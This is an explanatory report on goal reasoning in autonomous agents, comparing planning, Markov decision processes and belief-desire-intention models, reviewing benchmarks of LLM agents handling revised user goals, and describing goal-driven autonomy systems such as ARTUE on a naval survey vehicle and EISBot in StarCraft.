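# Goal reasoning in autonomous agents: how agents change their own goals, and how this relates to belief-desire-intention systems, Markov decision processes and automated planning

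## Goals, plans and three ways to build an agent

Goal reasoning is the study of autonomous agents that decide, while they are running, which goals to pursue. An autonomous agent is a program, often one controlling a robot or vehicle, that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without step-by-step instructions from a person. In many designs, a person supplies the goal at the start and the agent works towards it until it succeeds or fails. An agent with goal reasoning can also form new goals and postpone or abandon existing ones. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), a survey of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes this as a continual process in which the agent reasons about its current goals and may change them.

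In this report, a goal is a condition that an agent tries to bring about or keep true. Researchers have several established ways of describing an agent that has a goal. The three most relevant here are automated planning, Markov decision processes and the belief-desire-intention model, which describe the same agent in rather different ways.

The machine can be a small unmanned underwater vehicle, which Aha's group later took to sea. Its operator gives it the task of travelling from a launch point to a start location, surveying a region of seabed from there and coming back. Navies use this kind of survey to look for mines, and the vehicle covers the region in parallel strips. On long missions it may be out of contact for weeks. It may also meet another vessel, which it can detect only by the sound of its engine or the pings of its active sonar. Pings are a sign that the vessel is hunting for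 it.

### The survey as a planning problem

In automated planning, a program called a planner computes a course of action that leads from a given state to a goal. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a current textbook, gives the standard definition. A planning domain is a triple Σ = (S, A, γ), where S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and γ(s, a) is the state that results from doing a in s. A planning problem adds an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states S_g. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if carrying it out from s₀ ends in a state in S_g.

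For a stripped-down version of the survey, two variables are enough to describe a state: where the vehicle is, and whether it has surveyed the region. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the vehicle can perform it, and effects:

- travel(x, y) requires the vehicle to be at x, and puts it at y;
- survey requires the vehicle to be at the start location, and makes "surveyed" true.

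The vehicle starts at the launch point with "surveyed" false, and in the goal state it is back there with "surveyed" true. The planner outputs ⟨travel(launch, start), survey, travel(start, launch)⟩. This problem has few enough states to solve by hand, but Nau (2007) points out in *Current Trends in Automated Planning* that even very simple problems can have many orders of magnitude more states than there are particles in the universe. Planners therefore work from compact descriptions like the one above instead of listing every state.

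The operator specifies the goal in S_g, and the planner takes it as an input, like the initial state. Aha notes that in this classical formulation nothing checks the plan during execution and the agent cannot change the goal. The formulation also assumes that the world changes only when the agent acts, that every action has one predictable result, and that the only objective is to reach a goal state. An instruction such as "never come within range of a hostile vessel" does not fit, because it applies to every state along the way. Nau concedes that these assumptions exclude most problems of practical interest. Other planners relax them by accepting states to avoid or a utility function to optimise.

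### The survey as a Markov decision process

Currents push underwater vehicles about, so "travel" will sometimes fail. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of action under that sort of uncertainty. Simari and Parsons (2004), in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, define it by five components:

- a finite set of states, as before;
- a finite set of actions, as before;
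- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ (travel might reach the start location nine times in ten and otherwise leave the vehicle adrift);
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for the immediate gain from doing a in s;
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

The output is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. It therefore includes an action for a vehicle that has drifted off course, which the three-step plan above lacks. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, R₀ + βR₁ + β²R₂ and so on.

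Suppose a completed survey is worth 100, losing the vehicle is worth −200, and the discount factor β is 0.9 per hour. The vehicle has nearly finished when it hears pings. If it carries on, it has a 0.7 probability of completing the survey at once and a 0.3 probability of being lost, so the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. If it withdraws to safety and completes the survey four hours later, the value is 0.9⁴ × 100, or about 66, so the best policy is to withdraw. The reward function is the same before and after the pings, although an observer might say that the vehicle had changed its goal.

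In an MDP, the reward function expresses the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the methods by which agents learn policies from reward, notes that the approach relies on the user to define this function. Researchers dispute whether a reward function can express every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that it can, because goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies two of the resulting restrictions. A reward function cannot represent outcomes that cannot be ranked against each other, or values that have no common scale. For example, an operator who refuses to say how many surveys a lost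 vehicle is worth still has a goal in the ordinary sense, but no reward function expresses it.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is about partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the state directly and has only observations that depend on it, as the vehicle has only sounds. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and its policy gives an action for each distribution.

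### The survey vehicle as a belief-desire-intention agent

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model starts instead from the problem that thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, observed that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its deliberation. Their remedy was for the agent to commit to a plan, so that it can ignore conflicting options and concentrate on how to carry the plan out.

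In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out the three components that give the model its name. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, such as the vehicle's estimate of its position or its classification of a sound as engine noise, and they can be wrong. Desires are what the agent would like, and they may conflict, as completing the survey tonight may conflict with staying away from other vessels. Intentions are what the agent has committed to doing, which for the vehicle is currently surveying the region.

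Authors differ on what an intention contains. Rao and Georgeff treat it as the chosen course of action, while Simari and Parsons describe intentions as the states the agent is committed to reaching. Bratman and colleagues allow for both, because their agent can adopt a partial plan, in which it settles on an end but may leave the means until later. They also separate the plans an agent has adopted from its plan library, a store of recipes for achieving particular effects. The vehicle's library might contain recipes for surveying a rectangle and for surfacing in an emergency, though the vehicle will not need most of its recipes on any given day.

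In a BDI agent, a goal is a desire while the agent merely favours it and becomes an intention when the agent commits to it. According to *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008), some programming frameworks give the agent all its goals at start-up, while others let it adopt new ones as it runs, for instance at the request of its owner or another agent. Simari and Parsons list, among the standard parts of a BDI agent, a function that produces desires from current beliefs and intentions. The designer still writes that function, but it gives the model a place for new goals to appear during a mission, which both the classical planning problem and the MDP lack.

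### Kinds of goal

Completing the survey is an achievement goal because the condition is false now and the agent tries to make it true. Keeping the battery above a safe reserve is a maintenance goal because the condition already holds and the agent tries to preserve it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues express the difference in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. An achievement goal for a condition φ is ◇φ, "φ holds eventually", and a maintenance goal is □φ, "φ holds always". The notation can also express a goal to hold depth only until the survey ends (φ U ψ, "φ until ψ"), or a goal that lets the vehicle drift out of its lane as long as it always returns, □(¬φ → ◇φ).

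All of these are declarative goals, because they describe states of the world. A procedural goal is a goal to carry out certain actions, such as running the lawnmower pattern. Agent programmers have often preferred procedural goals for speed, since an event can trigger a ready-made procedure with little deliberation. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, argue that an agent needs both. Without a description of the state it is trying to reach, an agent cannot check whether it has succeeded, whether success has become impossible, or whether two of its goals interfere with each other.

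Their example is a hungry cat that plans to jump on a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Somebody moves the chair, so the cat plans another route by way of a shelf, finds food on the shelf and eats there. It achieves its goal even though its first plan failed. If somebody had moved the food instead, the cat would have carried out its plan and still gone hungry. Similarly, the vehicle could complete every strip of the pattern with a faulty sensor and still not achieve its goal.

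Goals also differ in why the agent has them. A subgoal is one that the agent holds only as a step towards another of its goals, and any other goal is a top-level goal. Aha's operator gave the vehicle "reach the start location" as a separate goal, but its only purpose is to make the survey possible. If the operator cancelled the survey, the vehicle would have no reason to go there, though it would still have a reason to come home. Ordinary planners routinely create and discard subgoals, but the harder questions in goal reasoning concern top-level goals.

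### A change of plan and a change of goal

If a current pushes the vehicle off its route and it computes a new route to the same region, it has changed its plan, which is usually called replanning. If it detects pings, breaks off the survey and heads for a safe point, it has changed its goal, at least temporarily. An agent can try replanning before it changes its goal. Aha describes an air-combat agent that responds to some surprises by having its planner look for another way to achieve the current goal, and it needs a new goal only if the planner fails.

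Whether the retreat counts as a change of goal or a change of plan depends largely on how the operator worded the goal. If the goal is "the region is surveyed", the retreat interrupts it. If the goal is "the region is surveyed and the vehicle comes home undamaged", a planner with a good model of hostile vessels could produce the same retreat as a detour, without changing the goal. The MDP above is the extreme case, since its reward function already weighs the survey against the vehicle and any response to the pings is part of the policy. The distinction still matters because somebody had to anticipate the hostile vessel to assign a penalty to meeting it, and Aha is interested in environments where nobody can feasibly specify the right goal for every situation.

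### How goal reasoning became a research topic

Researchers worked on these problems for decades under other names. Aha's survey goes back to Soar, a general architecture for intelligent behaviour, in which Laird and Newell introduced "universal subgoaling" in 1983. When the program reached an impasse, it set itself the subgoal of resolving that impasse. Later work moved closer to top-level goals. Coddington's MADbot (2006) generated goals from a model of its own motivations, and Cox (2007) described an agent for continuous operation that combined planning, execution and goal generation. Aha credits Cox's design as a direct inspiration. Choi's 2011 extension of another architecture, Icarus, drew top-level goals from a long-term memory and ranked them by priority.

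Researchers first organised under a shared name in 2010, when the AAAI conference hosted a Workshop on Goal-Directed Autonomy. A workshop on "self-motivated agents" followed at Lehigh University in 2012, and a third meeting, in Baltimore in December 2013, used the title "Goal Reasoning". In the report of that meeting, *Goal Reasoning*, Aha, Cox and Munoz-Avila (2013) acknowledged that the topic was not new, but said that it had seldom been studied intensively and had no mature applications. Further workshops took place in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The organisers numbered the meetings inconsistently. Aha, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning*, call the 2015 meeting the fourth, while the editors of a later special issue give that number to the 2016 meeting, having left the Lehigh workshop out of their history.

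That special issue appeared in the journal *AI Communications*. Its editorial, *Special Issue on Goal Reasoning* (Roberts, Borrajo and colleagues, 2018), introduces extended versions of seven of the fourteen papers submitted to the 2016 workshop. Their subjects include predicting when new goals will arrive and explaining unexpected observations. Each workshop the editorial lists received between eleven and fifteen submissions, which suggests a small and fairly steady field. One of the seven papers reports on the underwater vehicle, which to the editors' knowledge was the first to run this kind of goal reasoning on board.

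## What is lost when goals are fixed and supplied by a user

In the classical planning version of the survey, the operator specified the goal before launch and the vehicle kept it until the end. That design assumes that the goal is static while the agent acts and that a user supplies it. These assumptions usually occur together, but either can fail while the other holds.

### Two separate assumptions

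Suppose the vehicle surfaces halfway through the survey and the operator radios it to survey the neighbouring region instead. The goal has changed, but a user supplied both goals. Planning researchers have allowed for this for some time. Aha mentions continual planning, in which operators can give an agent additional goals while it runs.

If the operator launches the vehicle without a particular task, it might find a gap in its charts, adopt the goal of surveying the gap, and keep that goal until the survey is done. The goal is fixed, but no user supplied it. When the vehicle detects pings during an assigned survey and retreats to a safe point, it replaces the assigned goal with one of its own, so neither assumption holds.

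Goals can change even in a completely predictable world. In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues give the example of adventure games, in which a player explores a small world and completes quests. Every action has a definite result, and nothing happens unless the player acts, so these games satisfy nearly all the assumptions of classical planning. A classical planner still cannot play them systematically, because it cannot handle a change of goal. They call the usual planning problem "closed" and one that requires goal reasoning "open".

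The phrase "fixed goal" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the designers' goals or the program's. The engineers who design the vehicle decide in advance what the whole system should achieve, such as finding mines and coming home, and they rarely change these goals. The running program has its own goals, such as reaching the start location or recharging the battery, which it adopts and drops as it runs. Goal reasoning is about the program's goals. The vehicle can abandon a survey without any change in its designers' goals, which the designers would use to judge whether abandoning it was right. Even if the vehicle was designed with the single goal of serving the navy, that goal doesn't determine what the program should do when it detects pings.

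### The argument for goal reasoning

The case for letting an agent choose some of its own goals runs roughly as follows:

1. While an agent is running, its current goal may stop being the one its operator would want it to pursue.
2. In some of these cases, no new plan for the current goal would help.
3. The agent cannot always reach its operator in time to get a different goal.
4. Nobody can write down in advance which goal the agent should pursue in every situation it might meet.
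5. So the agent must work out some goals for itself at run time, or the operator must accept the losses.

Aha singles out two conditions as especially relevant to goal reasoning, the unreachable operator and the missing instructions. The first is easy to accept for some machines, such as the survey vehicle or a rover on Mars, which waits many minutes for a reply from Earth. In air combat, the operator may be a pilot in a nearby aircraft who is too busy to answer.

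Aha expresses the other condition as a function F_g : S → G, which assigns a goal in G to every situation in S. If a designer could supply the complete function, the agent would only have to look up the goal for its situation. The number of situations is one obstacle to writing such a function, but it doesn't rule one out, because a short rule such as "if there are pings, retreat" covers a great many situations at once.

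The more serious difficulty is that designers can hardly write specific rules for what they do not foresee. Weber, Mateas and Jhala point out in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* that players of real-time strategy games invent strategies and tactics that the developers did not anticipate.

A catch-all rule to go home in any situation that the other rules do not cover would make the function formally complete and would often be a sensible precaution, but it would also be wasteful. When Aha's vehicle detected engine noise without pings, it inferred that a vessel was nearby, formed no new goal and carried on with the survey. A vehicle that went home at every surprise would have abandoned the mission. The premise is therefore more plausible as the claim that nobody can write a complete function that also assigns *good* goals.

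### Failures that a new plan does not repair

The claim that replanning is sometimes useless needs examples, and there are at least four kinds.

**The goal becomes impossible.** Fishing nets now close off the whole survey region. The planner finds no route and reports failure, which is correct but leaves the vehicle with nothing to do. The result is worse if the planner's model does not include the nets, because the planner may keep producing plans that fail until the battery is flat.

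**The goal becomes pointless.** The navy wanted the survey so that a convoy could pass, but the convoy has since taken another route. Every action still goes as the plan predicted, so nothing prompts the vehicle to replan. Replanning wouldn't help anyway, because the new plan would still be for the same survey. To recognise the problem, the vehicle would need news of the convoy and a record of why the operator wanted the survey, which a set of goal states doesn't include.

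**A danger becomes more urgent.** If the vehicle's only goal is to survey the region, a new plan still leads it into the region where the hostile vessel is. In the sea trials that Aha reports, the vehicle instead adopted the goal of reaching a safe point, circled there until the other vessel left, and then resumed its survey. Losing a vehicle is expensive. Aha notes that four of the US Navy's underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, went missing during a training exercise in 2010 and took an intense search to find.

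**A better opportunity appears.** On its way to the region, the vehicle passes an object that looks like a mine. An agent that replans only after a failure would not consider the object, because its plan is still working. In simulations of Aha's air-combat agent, the chance to switch to a more viable target was the second most common reason for forming a new goal, after events that did not match what the agent expected from its plan.

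Like the retreat from the pings, all four examples depend on how the operator worded the goal. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no common basis for telling problems that need a new goal from those that need a repaired plan. A fixed cost function that already weighed the dangers and opportunities would remove some of the need for a new goal, so the examples show the limits of replanning towards a *narrow* goal.

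### Where the argument does not apply

An operator who is always available can supply a new goal whenever the old one fails, but the agent may still have to notice the failure. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools on behalf of a simulated user, includes tasks that are impossible as stated. The agent must detect this, tell the user and ask for an alternative goal.

Aha adds in a note that the case for goal reasoning is weaker when an operator is available, but that it can still be useful because the operator may not want to answer every question. Fighter pilots who each led one to three simulated aircraft controlled by Aha's agent reported that it reduced their workload.

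If the goal function is complete, the agent only has to look up its goal. Designers can get closest to a complete function in narrow, well-documented jobs. TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft, started with a hierarchy of goals that encoded doctrine, missions and tactics. Aha observes that a complete hierarchy of this sort would remove the need to deliberate about goals.

Aha's own underwater vehicle also comes close to looking up its goals in a table. The designers decided beforehand that it should respond to pings by heading for a safe point, and a simple set of rules produced that goal and gave it a high priority. The vehicle did have to infer from the sounds that a hostile vessel was in range, since an agent can't use a table of situations and goals without knowing which situation it is in. But the trials don't show it coping with an event that nobody had foreseen.

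Aha accepts that the ability to change goals is useful only if the agent meets situations that warrant a change.

### What happens when users revise a goal

Recent benchmarks provide some evidence about the assumption that goals are static. Most test agents built on large language models (LLMs), which receive their goals in ordinary language. When an operator revises a goal, an LLM agent receives another message and has to work out which parts of the earlier request still stand, whereas a classical planner receives a new set of goal states and can start again.

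Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAREV*, published in October 2026, tested this with web agents, which operate websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. They adapted 181 tasks from two existing collections, one of website navigation and the other of longer research tasks. Each task begins with an incomplete or provisional request, and the user revises it along the way. If the user first asks for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles, for example, there are three ways to revise the request:

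- an additive revision keeps the earlier requirements and adds another, such as nonstop flights only (76 tasks);
- an unconditional override replaces a requirement, for instance by asking for an overnight flight instead (62 tasks);
- a conditional override replaces it only if the agent finds that some condition holds, so that an overnight flight becomes acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more (43 tasks).

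The revision arrives when the agent reaches a particular stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results. The benchmark counts a task as a success only if the agent meets every requirement, and the average task has about seven. An LLM judge also examines up to three actions after each revision to decide whether the agent has responded appropriately.

| Model | Tasks fully successful | Average share of requirements met | Appropriate immediate response |
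|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 0.698 | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 42.5% | 0.735 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 0.604 | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 0.681 | 68.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 28.2% | 0.598 | 68.8% |

The models responded to revisions at almost the same rate, although their success rates differed by up to 15 percentage points. An appropriate immediate response also only weakly predicted the outcome. Four of the models eventually met a share of a revision's requirements that was only 0.02 to 0.05 higher after an appropriate response than after an inappropriate one. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the difference was 0.12.

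Many of the tasks are hard even when the goal stays fixed, so the success rates alone don't show how much changing a goal hurts performance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared 30 of the additive tasks with versions in which the user stated all the requirements at the start. On the research tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol met 0.307 of the requirements when it had them all from the start and 0.429 when they arrived in stages. Across the five models, staged delivery improved 48 of the 150 results, worsened 42 and left 60 unchanged. Qwen3.8-Flash did better with staged delivery on both collections of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on both. The average gain from staged delivery across models and collections was only about 0.01, and the agents took about six more actions per task.

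This comparison covers only additive revisions, the mildest kind, which never require the agent to give anything up and lead to the same final goal as the fixed version. The overrides, which make part of the earlier goal obsolete, have no fixed-goal counterpart in the study. Comparing them with the additive revisions doesn't isolate the effect of the revision, because the tasks themselves differ. All five models scored lower on unconditional overrides than on additive revisions in the navigation collection, but higher in the research collection. The ranking also warrants caution because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has the highest success rate, helped construct the tasks and judged the results.

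DynaRev indicates more clearly how an agent should take in a revision, although only for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues combined the accumulated instructions into a single up-to-date request and let the agent carry on, its average score rose from 0.647 to 0.718 and its number of actions fell from 50.3 to 44.9. Resetting the browser, which discarded the agent's progress, lowered the score to 0.586 and raised the number of actions to 59.7. Combining the instructions and also resetting the browser gave the lowest score, 0.525. All versions had the same limit of 100 actions, so an agent that started again had fewer left.

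Two earlier benchmarks do not measure the cost of revision either. In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), simulated customers of banks, shops and airlines switch to a new request mid-conversation. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of these shifts and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. But to count as recovering, an agent only had to acknowledge the new goal and avoid handing the customer over to a human.

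In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks with additions, corrections and retractions. The uninterrupted agents never received this new information but still had to satisfy the final request, so the comparison measures the value of receiving the updates. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 5.45% of tasks with no interruptions and 41.82% with three, because each interruption provided information it needed.

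*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from DynaRev. Its tasks, which included programming, mathematics and database queries, each came in two versions. In one, the user stated the final request directly. In the other, the user reached the same request through a conversation, replacing some details and withdrawing others. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the request directly, 29% to 45% after conversations with the fewest changes, and 18% to 26% after those with the most.

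Long conversations can confuse a model even if the request stays the same, so the researchers also tried conversations of the same length in which the user stated the request at the start and then only confirmed it. The average score in these conversations was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the conversations with revisions. Most of the loss therefore came from the revisions and how the user expressed them.

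This is good evidence that revising a goal can make current LLM agents perform worse, but the size of the effect depends on the test. The researchers designed the conversations to be difficult, and the user never restated the final request. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that a separate program that tracked the current requirements raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467 on conversations of medium difficulty. Supplying the exact final request while keeping the old conversation in view raised it to 0.549, still well below 0.778. This agrees with the DynaRev result that an agent does better with a clear statement of its current goal, and suggests that the statement alone does not remove the influence of the old goal.

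In most of these tasks the agent answers only after the last revision, so it has no half-finished work to abandon, but a robot may well have some. The *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) includes a simulated task in which the instruction changes from placing a can of alphabet soup to placing cream cheese. The robot achieved the new goal in 4 of 15 runs with a limit of 300 actions, and in all 15 with a limit of 600. In all of those runs, it finished placing the soup before turning to the cream cheese.

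## How an agent forms a new goal

An agent can get a new goal from a user who revises a request, but a survey vehicle that detects pings while out of radio contact has to form one itself. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) proposed goal-driven autonomy (GDA), a model of how an agent could do this. They also built an agent based on the model, called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events).

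In GDA, the agent predicts the result of each action in its plan. If an observation contradicts the prediction, the agent looks for a cause and then decides whether the cause calls for a different goal. Researchers have since adapted the model for video games, simulated air combat and the underwater vehicle.

### The goal-driven autonomy cycle

GDA adds a controller to an ordinary planner. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, define the environment as a tuple Σ = (S, A, F, γ). S and A are the states and actions of classical planning, and F is a set of exogenous events, which the agent does not cause, such as the arrival of another vessel. The transition function γ : S × (A ∪ F) → 2^S differs from the classical one because it covers events as well as actions and returns a set of possible next states instead of a single one (2^S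 is the set of all subsets of S). The agent works from a model of this environment, M_Σ, which may be incomplete or wrong.

The planner takes M_Σ, the current state s and the current goal g. A classical planner would return only a plan, but a GDA planner returns two sequences:

- the plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩;
- the expectations X = ⟨x₁, …, xₙ⟩, where xᵢ is a set of constraints that the state should satisfy after action aᵢ.

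For the three-step survey plan, x₁ is that the vehicle is at the start location, x₂ is that it is still there and the region is surveyed, and x₃ is that it is back at the launch point with the region surveyed. The controller sends the actions for execution, monitors the results and performs up to four steps.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy detection | the observed state and the expectation xᵢ | a discrepancy d, or nothing |
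| Explanation generation | the state and d | an explanation e, which is a hypothesis about the cause of d |
| Goal formulation | the state, d and e | a new goal g′, or nothing |
| Goal management | g′ and the set of pending goals G_P | an updated G_P, and the goal in it that the planner should pursue next |

If there is no discrepancy, the agent continues with its plan. The goal manager may rank a new goal below the current one, so a new goal does not automatically replace the current one. The goal manager may also modify or delete pending goals. GDA cannot suspend a goal whose plan cannot be carried out, which is one reason Aha's group later developed fuller models of a goal's life cycle.

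GDA treats the planner as a black box, so researchers can combine it with almost any planner. Because GDA doesn't prescribe an algorithm for any of the four steps, an agent's performance depends heavily on how its designers implement each one.

### One cycle in the underwater vehicle

Aha's group adapted ARTUE to run on a single-core computer on board the underwater vehicle. The agent's state description includes the vehicle's location, depth, speed and heading, and any sound, already classified as "engine noise" or "active pings". To find discrepancies, the agent removes the facts it expected from the facts it observes and checks whether any remain. It compares numbers separately, with a tolerance.

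Suppose the vehicle is on its way to the survey region. Its current goal g is to reach the start location, and the expected state contains no sounds. The vehicle then detects the sound of an engine, so d = {engine noise}. The explanation generator searches for events, or changes to the agent's initial assumptions, that would account for the sound, and produces e = "a vessel is within range". No rule connects this explanation to a goal, so goal formulation produces no new goal and the vehicle continues.

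Next it detects a ping. Now d = {active ping} and e = "a hostile vessel is within range". A rule matches this situation and produces the goal g′ = "at the safe point" with a high priority. The goal manager ranks g′ above the survey, and the planner returns a route to the safe point and new expectations. When the pings stop, the explanation generator concludes that there is no longer a hostile vessel in the region. The agent returns to its earlier goal, and the planner works out how to finish the mission.

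Aha reports 25 simulated trials of this scenario, with the other vessel's behaviour and route varied at random. The vehicle responded appropriately in all of them. The group then ran six trials with a real vehicle in Chesapeake Bay, though the other vessel and its sounds were still simulated. That vessel was hostile in three trials and neutral in three, and the vehicle formed the correct goal each time. "Appropriately" has a narrow meaning here, because the vehicle retreated according to the designers' own rule for pings. The trials show that the whole cycle can run correctly on a small vehicle's own computer in calm water. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues, who carried them out, describe the work as preliminary.

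### Where the cycle goes wrong

The underwater vehicle's planner gives each numerical expectation a range of acceptable values, because a vehicle at sea is never exactly where its plan predicts. If the planner expected an exact position, every reading would be a discrepancy and the agent would spend its time explaining ordinary drift. But if the range is too wide, a current could push the vehicle out of its survey lane without the agent noticing. Aha describes the ranges in the bay trials as generous, and there was little drift to test them.

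Some events, such as the convoy's change of route, never contradict the plan, so they don't start the cycle and the agent needs another kind of trigger. In *R-HTN* (2026), some agents also check their situation against built-in directives, such as a ban on entering certain zones. The test δ(s) is true if the current state s violates a directive, and δ(πₙ(s)) is true if the next n actions would lead to a violation. The second test lets an agent react before anything has gone wrong. But somebody still has to write the directive, and one about forbidden zones would not help with the convoy.

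A wrong explanation can lead to the wrong goal. When the pings stop, the underwater vehicle concludes that the hostile vessel has left. But a vessel drifting with its sonar and engine off would be just as silent, and the vehicle would resume surveying nearby.

An agent can sometimes choose a sensible goal before it has a complete explanation. *Goal Substitution in Response to Surprises* (by Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues, in the 2013 workshop volume that Aha co-edited) describes a simulated car that meets ice for the first time and loses traction as it turns. The car normally corrects its course by turning the wheel further, but a version of the agent that did this crashed into the building on the corner. At this point, the cause could be the ice or failed brakes. Either way, the car's actions no longer have their predicted effects, and a new plan for the same route would rely on those same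 actions.

The full version of the agent therefore suspends its route and adopts the goals of regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction of the skid and brakes, misses its turn, stops beyond the ice and works out a new route. Afterwards it adds ice to its list of hazards and drives around the next patch. The demonstration covers a single scenario, and the safety rules were ready in advance. Still, the agent has a good reason to change its goal instead of replanning, because the planner's model has become unreliable.

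According to Roberts and colleagues, a later paper in their special issue proves that an agent does not need to know the true explanation, although narrowing down the candidates can guide it towards more reasonable actions. For example, whether the other vessel is hostile affects what the vehicle should do far more than which navy the vessel belongs to.

Goal formulation fails when no rule covers the situation. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that ARTUE cannot respond properly to a novel situation if nobody has encoded the knowledge it needs to select a goal. With hand-written rules, GDA can handle events that the plan did not predict, but only if the designers foresaw them.

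The last step, ranking the goals, can go wrong even if every earlier step is right. In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) criticise their earlier vehicle for choosing its next goal without estimating what resources the goal would use or how it would affect the rest of the mission. A vehicle that goes off to identify another vessel may not have enough power left to finish its survey.

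Their new model gives each task a reward and a set of costs, chiefly time and risk, and selects a whole sequence of goals that fits within a budget. In early results, none of the four methods for choosing the sequence beat both of the simpler baselines on reward and risk at once, although one incurred less risk than either baseline.

### ARTUE in the Navy simulation

The first substantial tests of GDA took place in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, summarise the three scenarios:

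- In Scouting, ARTUE's ship begins with the goal of identifying nearby ships. A submarine attacks without warning, and ARTUE adds the goal of finding and destroying it.
- In Iceberg, the ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises. ARTUE adds the goals of seeking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship.
- In SubHunt, the ship has to find and destroy a submarine, and also has to sweep the mines that the submarine lays.

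ARTUE forms these goals from what its designers call principles. Each principle specifies a type of situation, the goal to form in it, and an intensity, which is a fixed number representing the goal's importance. An expert wrote the principles for the Navy scenarios by hand.

The researchers compared ARTUE with two simpler agents. One planned only once, before the scenario began, and the other replanned for its original goal whenever it found a discrepancy. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) extends the tests to a second simulation. It reports that ARTUE outperformed both agents in scenarios that required reasoning about objects and facts the agent could not observe, and in scenarios that offered opportunities outside its current mission.

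These are the cases in which GDA should help. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the GDA cycle, because ARTUE also had more knowledge. In Iceberg, one of ARTUE's principles covers rescuing people from a sinking ship. An agent that only replans its cargo delivery has no goal of rescuing anyone, however good its planner is. The result therefore reflects both the expert's list of worthwhile goals and the mechanism that chooses among them.

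Molineaux and colleagues also tested ARTUE with parts removed and concluded that each component was necessary. McKenney and Ruml, who believe a capable planner could do the whole job, consider this weak evidence. They compare it to taking the carburettor out of a car engine, which will then run badly. That does not prove that every engine needs one, since fuel injection might work better.

### StarCraft and air combat

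Weber and colleagues applied GDA to StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army in real time and can't see most of what the enemy is doing. Their agent, EISBot, simplifies the model considerably by using five fixed detectors rather than generating new expectations with every plan. These detect a new type of enemy unit, a new type of enemy building, an enemy expansion, an attack, or a shift in the balance of forces.

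EISBot uses rules of the form "if d then e" to link these discrepancies to seven possible explanations, and rules of the form "if e then g" to link the explanations to goals. For example, if EISBot sees an egg that will hatch into a unit that can turn invisible, it infers that its opponent is building invisible units and adopts the goal of building units that can detect them. The four types of goal are to carry out a particular strategy, expand, attack and retreat. EISBot can pursue several goals at once, but only one at each of the strategic, economic and tactical levels.

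EISBot won 73% of 300 games against the game's built-in opponent, which chooses a script at the start of each match and follows it to the end. EISBot did best, winning 86%, against the one faction with only one script. Against people on a competitive server, it won 37 games and lost 63, which placed it above 48% of the players there. Twice, a player who had beaten EISBot lost the next game to it. Weber and colleagues present this as the best illustration of its ability to adapt.

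The experiments didn't include a version of EISBot without GDA, so we can't tell from the win rates how much the cycle contributed. A clearer but more modest benefit is that the rules for choosing goals are separate from the code that carries them out, so a programmer can change one without rewriting the other.

The air-combat agent, called the Tactical Battle Manager (TBM), flies unmanned aircraft alongside a human pilot in battles that start at distances over 100 kilometres. The TBM has a list of desires, such as staying safe or disrupting the enemy's movements, and each desire is a function that scores the current situation between 0 and 1. A goal is a list of preferred scores, g = ⟨pref₁, …, pref_m⟩. For example, a goal to withdraw might combine a high score for safety with a low one for disruption.

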